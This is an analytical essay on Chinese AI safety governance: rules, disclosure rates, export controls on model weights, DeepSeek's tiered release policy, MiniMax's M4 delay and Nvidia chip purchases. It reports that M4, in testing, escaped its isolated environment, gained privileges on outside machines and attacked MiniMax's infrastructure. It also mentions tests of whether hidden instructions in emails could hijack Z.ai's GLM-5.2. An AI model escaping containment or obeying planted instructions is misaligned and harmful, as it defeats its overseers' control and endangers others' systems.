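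The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another government-affiliated institute, already tests models and works with the AI Industry Alliance to get companies to take part. In a November 2025 report, it assessed 15 code-writing models from Z.ai (then called Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high-risk. One worry was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code out of them. But CAICT mostly publishes such results without saying which model got which score, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. That probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also spares developers of dangerous models embarrassment.

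CAICT has also been selective about topics. Its safety benchmark once had categories for a model's "appeal for power" and hostility to humanity, but its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up (ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*). CAICT may have kept running the other tests in private.

The table sets out who issued each text and how far it binds companies.

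| Text | Issuer | Binding? | Catastrophic risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | CAC and six other bodies | Yes | Not the focus |
| Standard GB/T 45654-2025 | National standard, from TC260's work | No, but it is the easiest way to pass registration | Not the focus |
| Safety commitments, 2024 and 2025 | Two industry associations | No | Abuse in "frontier fields", from 2025 |
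| Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 | TC260, guided by the CAC | No | Loss of control, self-improvement, cyberattacks |
| Safety benchmark, begun July 2026 | Research centre under MIIT | No | Not among its six dimensions |
| Ethics-review measures, April 2026 | MIIT and nine other bodies | Yes | Depends on each committee |

### What developers publish

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looked for public safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. They were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Only 31 releases (3.6%) had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For nine releases (1.1%), the result was available by launch. The researchers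 found no safety disclosure for 813.

These numbers are very low, but they measure publication rather than testing. A company that registers a chatbot has to test it and give the CAC the results, which are never made public. CAICT's anonymous scores and DeepSeek's reported experiments wouldn't be counted either. The companies promised to assess models before release, which they could do without publishing anything.

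The total of 857 releases probably also makes the developers look worse than they are. It averages about 95 per company, so it must include many small or slightly altered versions of the same model, and few people would expect a separate safety report for each. Some of the releases date from years before anyone had asked for the tests. Counting only flagship models released since December 2024 would test the pledges more fairly.

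Even so, a total of only nine results available by launch is hard to explain away. The leading developers have released far more than nine important models since they signed, and publishing a table of scores costs little compared with training. A developer with good results would usually want customers to see them. Many companies may test mainly for what the CAC asks about, and buyers may rarely ask about anything else. Companies could also worry that publishing a finding of dangerous capabilities would give officials a reason to delay the model.

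When a model's weights are public, outsiders can fill some of the gaps by running their own tests. CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, tested whether instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents could make Z.ai's GLM-5.2 carry out an attacker's task. Z.ai had reported no results of its own on the model's resistance to this kind of hijacking. But outside tests usually come after release, when anyone may already have downloaded the weights.

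American companies are a useful baseline because they too have made voluntary promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies, all but two of them American, signed eight commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company uses outside red teams, and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

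That 53% isn't comparable with the 3.6% for Chinese releases, because the American study gave a company credit for any adequate evidence of a practice, while SemiAnalysis looked for a result for every model. A company with one well-documented flagship and 50 undocumented variants could do well on the first measure and terribly on the second. The American study also counts a lack of disclosure as failure, and it doesn't show whether the commitments changed what companies did.

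The two cases share a design fault. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future ones be precise, tailored to each company and publicly verifiable. Chinese officials learned a similar lesson from carmakers' promise to pay suppliers within 60 days.

Poor disclosure is also a problem outside China. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and France's Mistral. Mistral came last, even though it is based in the European Union, which has led the world in regulating AI.

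A request for safety tests meets several of the six conditions that make firms likely to obey. There are few leading developers, testing is cheap, and a lab loses little if its rivals don't follow. But officials haven't said which dangerous abilities a developer must test for, and outsiders can't see whether it has done so. Officials could fix both problems by asking each developer to publish the results of named tests on the day it launches a model. Journalists could then check compliance as easily as they checked the words in car advertisements.

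Zhang and colleagues want regulators to go further and require frontier safety policies, in which a developer announces in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Large developers in California have had to publish such policies since January 2026. Chinese companies could copy a local framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published in July 2025. It has "yellow lines" that call for extra safeguards and "red lines" that can halt development or release.

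### From guidance towards rules

Officials began to firm up some of the guidance in 2026. On 2 April MIIT and nine other bodies issued final measures on ethics reviews. Companies, universities and research institutes must set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they go ahead, and certain high-risk projects also need a review by experts. An earlier draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed that phrase, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Chinese AI rules have tended instead to get milder between draft and final text, as the rules on AI companions did the same month, except on protecting children.

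The ethics measures apply to projects rather than public services, so an ethics committee could in principle object to a training run before it started, which the CAC can't do through registration. But a committee of a company's own staff is unlikely to stop its most important product, and forming one is an easy way to comply symbolically. Companies may also send reviews to outside centres, though the same centre can't do both the initial and the expert review. When the measures came out, CAICT and another standards institute were still planning the detailed standards on risk assessment and procedure, so the measures' effect depends heavily on what those standards require.

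TC260 was also planning standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In a 90-page report that spring, it described 11 threats and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the threats are everyday problems such as leaked data and misused tools, but the report also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

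The most senior officials then joined in. On 29 June Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that called for better rules on ethics, testing and certification, and for a tiered system. Trivium China takes this to mean that Beijing is preparing to control the release of models (*State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026)). That may be right, but the meeting's call doesn't yet oblige anyone to run a test. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for officials to quickly build a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026)).

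China still has no national AI law. On 31 July a spokesperson for the state planner, the NDRC, said it would speed up work on one, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's innovation department, said much the same. He added that the government would set safety standards and ethical guidelines covering the whole life cycle of AI, and promised legislation on data, computing power and algorithms (Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026)). Neither official published a draft or gave a date.

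Several bodies have repeated this over five months, which suggests that the leadership wants some kind of law, but its contents are undecided. Legal scholars have proposed several versions, including a 13-page one from Nanjing University that would leave most details to ministries. In April two articles in state media argued against a comprehensive law, one of them on the grounds that conditions weren't ripe. The NDRC's spokesperson said in July that he wanted AI to develop both quickly and steadily.

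In November, Chinese and foreign experts published a report on what stronger rules might contain, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. It also reviewed 24 countries and found most of them weak on checking whether developers keep their commitments. Staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax were among the contributors. The report doesn't represent their employers' positions, but their involvement suggests that some people inside these companies would accept much stricter tests than those whose results the companies now publish.

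Developers may also have a legal reason to follow standards before they become compulsory. In an opinion issued in the autumn, China's Supreme People's Court said that providers of generative AI software are liable for harm only if they are at fault. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous the software is, the more care is expected of developers and providers (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). A company that skipped a recommended test might find it harder to persuade a judge that it had been careful, though it is too early to know how courts will treat such standards.

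This makes it difficult to tell why developers undertook the next round of voluntary safety work. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that DeepSeek published a systemic-risk policy in December 2026. The company may have been responding to two years of guidance, or preparing for rules it expected within months.

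## Have AI developers held back models when asked?

In its December policy, DeepSeek promised tests and said when it would refuse to publish a model's weights. The second commitment is a much bigger concession for a company that made its name with open models. Other Chinese developers delayed or weakened models in the second half of 2026, after officials had begun to discuss limits with some of them. But the officials mainly discussed keeping the best models from foreigners, while the developers mostly said they were worried about hackers.

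### Talks without instructions

Lawyers had publicly proposed limits before the ministries' talks began. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested the three tiers of filing, security review and near-prohibition at a roundtable that China's Supreme People's Court convened in May 2026, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, such as those that could help someone make a biological weapon or find weaknesses in software.

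The commerce ministry then held closed meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and early July. The Straits Times reports that officials from the state planner, the NDRC, also attended. The meetings covered limits on both open and closed models, and one source said they also covered making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under the national security law. Two sources said the scope was still under discussion and might cover only future models. The companies therefore knew what worried the officials but not what they would be required to do.

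Chinese officials were worried partly because they feared Washington might use Mythos, an Anthropic model for cybersecurity professionals, against them. In June the American government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners away from its most advanced models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted a similar power, and notes that Chinese regulators had no standard way to block a model before release or decide who could use it. Chatbot registration doesn't give them this control, because it doesn't cover model files that a company uploads to a foreign website.

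On 16 July Moonshot launched Kimi K3, just the kind of model that the officials had been discussing. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company called it the largest open-weight system yet, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). Independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks. On 21 July the Financial Times reported that the ministry was still consulting AI and chip firms about tighter export controls, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

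Moonshot's release of K3 may not have been defiance. The sources who described the meetings didn't name Moonshot among the companies present, and nobody has reported that officials asked it to wait. The release shows only that almost three weeks of news about possible limits didn't deter a leading developer.

Moonshot also had reason to think that Beijing liked open models. Cheung and Wang explain that published weights let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the best models, and let the government and the armed forces run those models offline on classified data. Open models also win users in developing countries. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models adds little risk, because few people have enough computing power to run them on a dangerous scale.

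Developers have their own reasons to publish their models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that openness helped DeepSeek attract attention, which start-ups need to find investors and staff. It also suits companies that lack the chips to serve every user themselves. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but reversed that decision after DeepSeek's R1 succeeded. One of its directors said that Americans wouldn't accept a Chinese company's paid service unless the company was open.

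### Z.ai waits two weeks

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. In the meantime only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On a harder test of exploiting real flaws, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai compared.

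Z.ai then published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models that are best at hacking. Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 after publication. The delay gave defenders a short head start and the company time to improve the model, but it didn't keep a capable hacking tool from anyone for long.

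Z.ai's two-week delay also isn't much longer than developers sometimes wait anyway. Moonshot had planned to release K3's weights 12 days after the model's launch. Z.ai's delay differs in its stated reason and in the access for security partners.

### What the October draft would restrict

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries invited comments until 15 November on the 40 technologies they planned to ban or restrict. In the same announcement, they told companies to register exports of those technologies immediately. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, including for exports already under way. The proposed restrictions were therefore a signal, but the duty to register was already binding.

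The announcement leaves the technical limits to an annex. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) reports a summary of them by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, CCTV. According to that summary, the limits cover a large model if it meets any one of three conditions: its training used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations), it has more than 2 trillion parameters, or its capability ranks in the global top ten.

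The parameter limit is the easiest for an outsider to apply, and Kimi K3 would exceed it. But developers can build very capable models with fewer parameters, and the ranking is presumably there to catch those. A model's rank can change quickly, though. One that ranked ninth at launch could drop out of the top ten a month later because rivals had released better models.

Other limits don't depend on size. The draft would ban the export of large models trained on "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", both legal categories for information the state considers sensitive. It would also ban exports of AI agents built mainly for defence, core government affairs or critical infrastructure, and restrict other agents above a certain level of performance.

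Developers could still publish weights easily. In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that 14 of the 40 technologies would be banned from export and 26 restricted. A company that wanted to open-source a restricted AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, so it could export almost as soon as it had reported the plan. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, which presumably includes K3. The rules would cover a company that installed a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers, but a company that ran the model on its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described the controls as "not the end of open weight".

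The draft is stricter about hacking. It would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding vulnerabilities. The spokesperson said that hostile groups could use such technology against critical infrastructure. Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson made clear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that can also write malicious code, so a cautious developer might weaken that ability before publishing the weights.

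DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian wrote that both had completed the process and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". They complied quickly with a rule that is easy to follow, since companies fill in a form with details such as the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. The post's wording suggests that officials were using registration as a kind of approval, although the announcement only requires companies to provide information. Neither company immediately replied to questions from Reuters, and the post doesn't specify which models they had registered.

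### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk. The company will assess cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that the company treats the publication of weights separately from its website and API, because the safeguards that run on its servers aren't included with the weights. Any model it intends to publish must therefore be tested without those safeguards.

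DeepSeek places each new model in one of three levels by comparing it with other developers' models:

- L1 models are weaker in the relevant area than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish their weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but not the frontier models that companies offer through controlled services. They need further analysis, safeguards and approval from an ethics committee.
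- L3 models match or beat those frontier models. DeepSeek can publish their weights only if it has written evidence of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

The company assigns a separate level in each of the four areas, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), so a model could be L1 for biology and L3 for hacking. The policy also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. A model that can deceive people but does not tend to is less worrying than one that deceives them unprompted.

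The levels depend on what rivals have already published. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, although its hacking ability hasn't changed.

This is sensible in that publishing a model adds little risk when criminals can already download a better one. But the same reasoning raises the limit every time somebody publishes a stronger model, so the least careful developer sets it for DeepSeek. GLM-5.3 may have raised it a long way, since it had beaten two leading American models on CyberGym before Z.ai published its weights. In the two-firm game, DeepSeek's position amounts to a promise to hold back for as long as its rivals do.

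DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The company may invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. 刘 adds that it is unclear whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety and business conflict. DeepSeek hasn't announced withholding a model under the policy.

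### MiniMax delays M4

On the same day, MiniMax launched M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters but uses only 66 billion of them for each token, or piece of text, it processes. The reported limit in the export draft doesn't mention active parameters, so M4's total appears to exceed it by more than a third. The company's technical report ranks M4 first among open-weight models on 27 of 30 benchmarks, but it is well behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on some coding tests, according to *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026).

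M4 was called an open-weight model before MiniMax had published its weights. MiniMax let people use M4 through its own paid services and said it would publish the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hoped to finish within weeks, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026), a product listing based on the company's launch page. MiniMax also reduced some of M4's hacking abilities in the public version. Approved security researchers would get a separate edition.

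MiniMax gave unusually specific reasons. Ma reports that during testing and training, M4 broke published modern encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. It also combined vulnerabilities to escape its isolated environment, gain extra privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company then strengthened its internal defences.

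MiniMax said it would offer the restricted abilities only to compliant research institutions in China. This limit is much closer to what the ministry had discussed than a two-week delay for everyone. A company concerned only about misuse could also have given access to trustworthy researchers in Singapore or Germany.

There is less evidence about the other developers. Ma writes that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have also reportedly announced new restrictions to prevent misuse, but doesn't say what they are. Concordia AI noted in October that ByteDance had a new safety department and, later that month, that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks. None of this shows that these companies withheld a model's weights. Alibaba had kept Qwen 3 Max closed even before the ministry's talks, and by January 2026 its technical team and managers reportedly disagreed over whether to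 publish weights or protect income from paid access. ByteDance's Doubao models were closed too, so neither company's closed models are evidence of a response to the meetings.

### Why did they hold back?

If the ministry's meetings had caused the restraint, the companies that attended should have held back more than the ones that didn't. The table compares the best-documented cases.

| Case | Reported at the meetings? | What the company held back | For how long |
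| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3, July | Not named | No restriction reported at launch | Weights came 11 days after launch |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3, August | Yes | Weights, except for security partners | Two weeks |
| DeepSeek's policy, December | Not named | Weights of L2 and L3 models, until approved | No model withheld so far |
| MiniMax's M4, December | Not named | Weights and some hacking abilities | Weeks for the weights, no stated end for the abilities |

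Z.ai moved before the others, but by December DeepSeek and MiniMax, which sources hadn't reported as attending the meetings, had adopted stricter limits than Z.ai's. This comparison can't rule out signalling, because the list of attendees may be incomplete and officials could have spoken to the two companies separately. Still, Z.ai's behaviour doesn't fit the reported subject of the talks very well. The ministry was considering limits on foreign access, but Z.ai applied its delay to Chinese and foreign users alike, then published the model worldwide.

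Ma quotes Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who calls the new limits "self-initiated". The quotation appeared in the *Global Times*, which used the story to argue that Chinese companies are responsible and that Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of their models. A state newspaper would have reason to describe the restraint as voluntary even if officials had asked for it.

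Law explains some details better than signalling does. China's ethics-review measures of April 2026 require AI companies to set up a committee, so DeepSeek had to create something like the one it announced, but the measures don't account for the committee's three levels or the decision to publish them. M4's Chinese-only edition fits the proposed export controls on hacking technology, and the registration duty was already in force when MiniMax launched the model. But the draft controls would have allowed MiniMax to open-source an ordinary restricted model with an automatic licence. The law therefore gives MiniMax a reason to remove hacking abilities but not to delay releasing the weights of the model without them.

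None of the December reports on DeepSeek and MiniMax mentions a final version of the export list. If the ministries hadn't adopted one by then, the companies were adjusting to restrictions that could still become milder, as the generative AI rules did in 2023. Their adjustments involved less guesswork than those of game publishers in December 2023, because the ministry was already using registration to collect details of what each company planned to export.

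DeepSeek's list of dangers seems to be influenced by the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's list is nearly identical but leaves out radiological and nuclear risks. It also uses the EU's term, "systemic risk". The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Those duties can apply to a Chinese company that offers its models in the EU.

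However, DeepSeek could have got a similar list from elsewhere. TC260 had already warned developers about loss of control, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and American developers publish policies that cover many of the same risks. Copying a foreign list is also an easy way to write a policy, so the resemblance may show where DeepSeek found its categories rather than why it wanted a policy.

Chinese companies also had to consider possible American restrictions. Cheung and Wang report that by July some people in Washington were discussing a ban on open-weight models from particular countries. In August the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. A company that hopes to keep its American users has good reason to show that it takes hacking seriously, regardless of what Beijing says.

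Delaying weights can also be profitable. While MiniMax alone can run M4, every user must buy access from MiniMax, either directly or through a service that passes requests to it. Once the weights are public, other cloud companies can offer the same model more cheaply. A few weeks of exclusive sales at launch, when interest is highest, could be worth a lot to a start-up. Staged release is also good publicity, because describing a model as too dangerous to publish suggests that it is very capable.

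This explains a delay better than it explains weaker abilities. MiniMax could have charged for exclusive access without cutting M4's hacking skills, which security companies would probably have paid for. Z.ai also earned little extra from its two-week delay, when only selected partners could use GLM-5.3.

The companies' own test results fit the pattern most closely. Z.ai and MiniMax both imposed limits because of hacking, the area in which they reported alarming results, and both described those results in some detail. The reported attack on MiniMax's own systems would have worried its managers even if no official had mentioned safety. But outsiders know about these results only from the companies, which also benefit from them as advertising. DeepSeek has published a procedure rather than an alarming result, so its policy may have been a response to what other developers were finding.

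The most likely explanation is that test results gave Z.ai and MiniMax a reason to be careful and that business interests made a short delay easy to accept. Chinese export law probably shaped who could get the stronger version of M4, and domestic and European rules shaped DeepSeek's policy. Officials' signals may have made these choices feel safer, since a company that held back a model in late 2026 could expect the ministry to approve of the decision. Nobody has yet shown that a Chinese developer withheld weights it wanted to publish just because officials asked.

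### Evidence that would separate the causes

The clearest evidence would be a record of what officials said to each company, and when. If DeepSeek and MiniMax received private requests in November, the case that signalling worked would be much stronger, especially if the requests mentioned model weights. If officials discussed only exports and registration, the companies would have chosen to delay or restrict weights for other reasons.

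The final export list will help show why MiniMax has limited access to its stronger edition. Suppose the ministries drop the proposed controls on hacking technology, or say they don't apply to general-purpose models. If MiniMax then offers the edition to researchers abroad, it was probably limiting access because of the law. If it keeps the edition in China, officials may have asked it to, or it may prefer partners it knows. Restoring the missing abilities to the public version would suggest that safety was not the main reason for removing them.

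The timing of the release of M4's weights could help test the commercial explanation. MiniMax has tied the release to the end of its safety evaluations. If it finishes them and keeps selling exclusive access, or suddenly publishes the weights when a competitor overtakes M4, income and competition would seem to matter more than test results. A long delay would be easier to interpret if the outside evaluators published their findings.

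Results from many models would be better evidence than one dramatic example. If developers held back models that did worryingly well on hacking tests and promptly published similar models that didn't, the tests would probably be driving their decisions. Chinese companies publish too few safety results for anyone to make that comparison. SemiAnalysis found results available at launch for only nine of 857 releases.

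Differences in how a company treats each market could show whether European rules matter. A company mainly trying to satisfy the EU might sign the EU's code, send it documents, or apply stricter conditions to models it offers there. DeepSeek's policy applies to published weights, which people anywhere can download, so the company can't easily set different conditions for Europeans.

DeepSeek's first L2 or L3 model will test the policy. The company could delay the model, publish it with an explanation of how the committee assessed the risks, or find that a rival has already published a stronger model and that its own no longer needs the committee's approval.

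## Did AI developers give up Nvidia chips when told to?

MiniMax could hold back M4's weights and keep building its next model, but a developer that stops buying good chips will find it harder to train one. From the summer of 2025, Chinese officials asked developers to buy fewer chips from Nvidia, the American company whose chips many of the world's leading models depend on. The developers soon gave up the weaker chips that Nvidia designs for China. They kept trying to get the better ones, and customs officers rather than persuasion kept most of those out.

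### From questions to customs checks

American export controls have limited what Nvidia can sell in China since 2022, so the company has made weaker chips, such as the H20, that stay within the limits. Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to license it again in July. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the CAC, publicly summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied.

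Officials spoke to Chinese buyers privately. In August Reuters reported that officials had asked companies including Tencent and ByteDance why they needed the H20 when they could buy Chinese chips. The same month The Information, an American technology news site, reported that regulators had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips, citing data security. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China. Several companies that had planned to buy tens of thousands of them told their suppliers to stop work. In October the newspaper reported that customs officers were checking for Nvidia chips at major ports.

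| Date | What officials did | How it became known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | CAC summoned Nvidia over the H20 | Public announcement |
| August 2025 | Officials questioned buyers about the H20 and told some to suspend Nvidia purchases | Unnamed sources |
| September 2025 | CAC told platforms to drop the RTX Pro 6000D | Unnamed sources |
| October 2025 | Customs stepped up checks at ports | Unnamed sources |
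| January 2026 | Customs told clearing agents not to admit the H200 | Unnamed sources |
| July 2026 | Officials told some developers they could buy a limited number of H200s | Unnamed sources |
| August 2026 | Officials licensed the first H200 imports, case by case | Press reports, then Nvidia's sales figures |
| September 2026 | The industry ministry, MIIT, asked firms about plans to buy the RTX Pro 5500 | Press reports |
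| November 2026 | Commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against American limits on remote access to chips | Public statement |

Both public messages were aimed at Americans. Private instructions are usually a poor way to coordinate rivals, but journalists reported these quickly, so each platform could read that its competitors had received the same message. Keeping the instructions private also made it easier for officials to change their minds in 2026, because they had no published ban to repeal.

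### The chips that firms gave up easily

Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter ending in late October. It reported total revenue of $57 billion for that quarter in its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The software company VectorShift's summary of the call puts H20 sales at only about $50 million and attributes the missing orders to geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China.

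The sales fell short by at least 97%, which is the best evidence in this case that signalling worked, because the reports of customs checks came only near the end of the quarter. But American policy accounts for some of the shortfall, since Washington had only just started issuing licences and had not settled how to collect the share of sales it wanted in return.

The companies may also have given up little. Reuters reported lukewarm demand for the RTX Pro 6000D before the CAC's instruction came to light, and some large firms had already decided not to order it. For companies that barely wanted the chip, the instruction was about as easy to obey as the request to stop calling a car "autonomous".

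### The chips that firms still wanted

The H200 was a harder test because, although it isn't Nvidia's newest processor, it is useful for training and has capabilities that Chinese chips can't yet match. President Trump cleared its sale to China in December 2025. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs authorities had told clearing agents that the chip wasn't permitted, and that officials had told companies to buy it only when necessary. Reports of approvals followed later that month. In July, however, Jeffrey Kessler, an American commerce official, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, although Washington had approved around ten buyers (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

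Developers kept asking for the chips throughout this period. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some if they specified how many they wanted and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) puts the likely total at under 200,000. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that this was less than half of what companies had requested, so they had probably asked for around 400,000 or more. The companies followed the procedure but hadn't accepted the aim of giving up Nvidia chips.

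The first H200 deliveries came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) notes that Nvidia still expected no revenue from data-centre chips in China.

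That forecast was too cautious. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This was about 48 times its H20 sales a year earlier, but only 2% of its $107.6 billion in worldwide data-centre revenue. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. The decision came a day after Washington issued new export rules, so a lack of H200 sales after that date isn't evidence that Chinese buyers were obeying Beijing.

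Many more chips may have been waiting at the border. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two unnamed people who put the stockpile in Hong Kong at about 600,000 H200s. Another source said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

The estimated stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. An eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in late 2025, or roughly $35,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips, which is consistent with several companies having received 10,000 each, but 600,000 chips would cost about $21 billion. Nvidia presumably charges less than resellers do, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. Either the estimate is too high, or most of the chips reached Hong Kong through sales that Nvidia didn't count as sales to China.

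Prices suggest demand for Nvidia's chips stayed strong. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for the same kind of server, three times the price a year earlier. If developers had lost interest, the price should have fallen. Demand for computing power was growing anyway, so import limits probably caused only part of the rise.

### Millions of orders for a desktop chip

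In September 2026 Nvidia launched the RTX Pro 5500, a chip for powerful desktop computers that complies with American export rules. The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) reports that this time MIIT asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many they planned to buy. Companies seem to have taken the question as encouragement. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that by 20 October the three companies had ordered more than 3 million, worth over $35 billion at list price. Chinese customers as a whole ordered more than 6 million.

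By early December the total had reportedly passed 10 million. 정 (2026), in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*, explains that ByteDance and other companies had found in early tests that they could link many of these chips together to pre-train small models. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, needs the most computing power. The chips have less memory than data-centre processors and process data more slowly, so using them this way costs more in electricity.

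The order totals exaggerate demand. Nvidia told partners that they might get only 5% to 10% of what they had requested, which gave buyers good reason to order far more than they needed. The company plans to make about 6 million chips for the whole world over the next one to two years.

Even so, much the same companies that dropped one export-compliant Nvidia product in 2025, when the CAC objected to it, later rushed to order another when MIIT asked about their plans. Regulators' attitudes evidently affected what the companies bought. The comparison is imperfect, because a year of growth in AI use had made computing power scarcer, and the two chips may not have been equally good value.

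### Why compliance was possible

Officials had only a handful of large buyers to deal with, and could call them all in within a few days. Large chip purchases are also hard to hide from a government because they involve server makers, import declarations and new data centres. Thousands of small mines kept bitcoin mining going, but there was no equivalent among the leading AI developers.

Customs made a bigger difference than these meetings. A platform that gives up better chips voluntarily may fall behind a competitor that doesn't, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When officers hold shipments at the port, the competitor doesn't get its chips either, so each company has less reason to worry about being the only one to obey. But stopping shipments is enforcement, so the low H200 imports of early 2026 can't count as a success for signalling alone.

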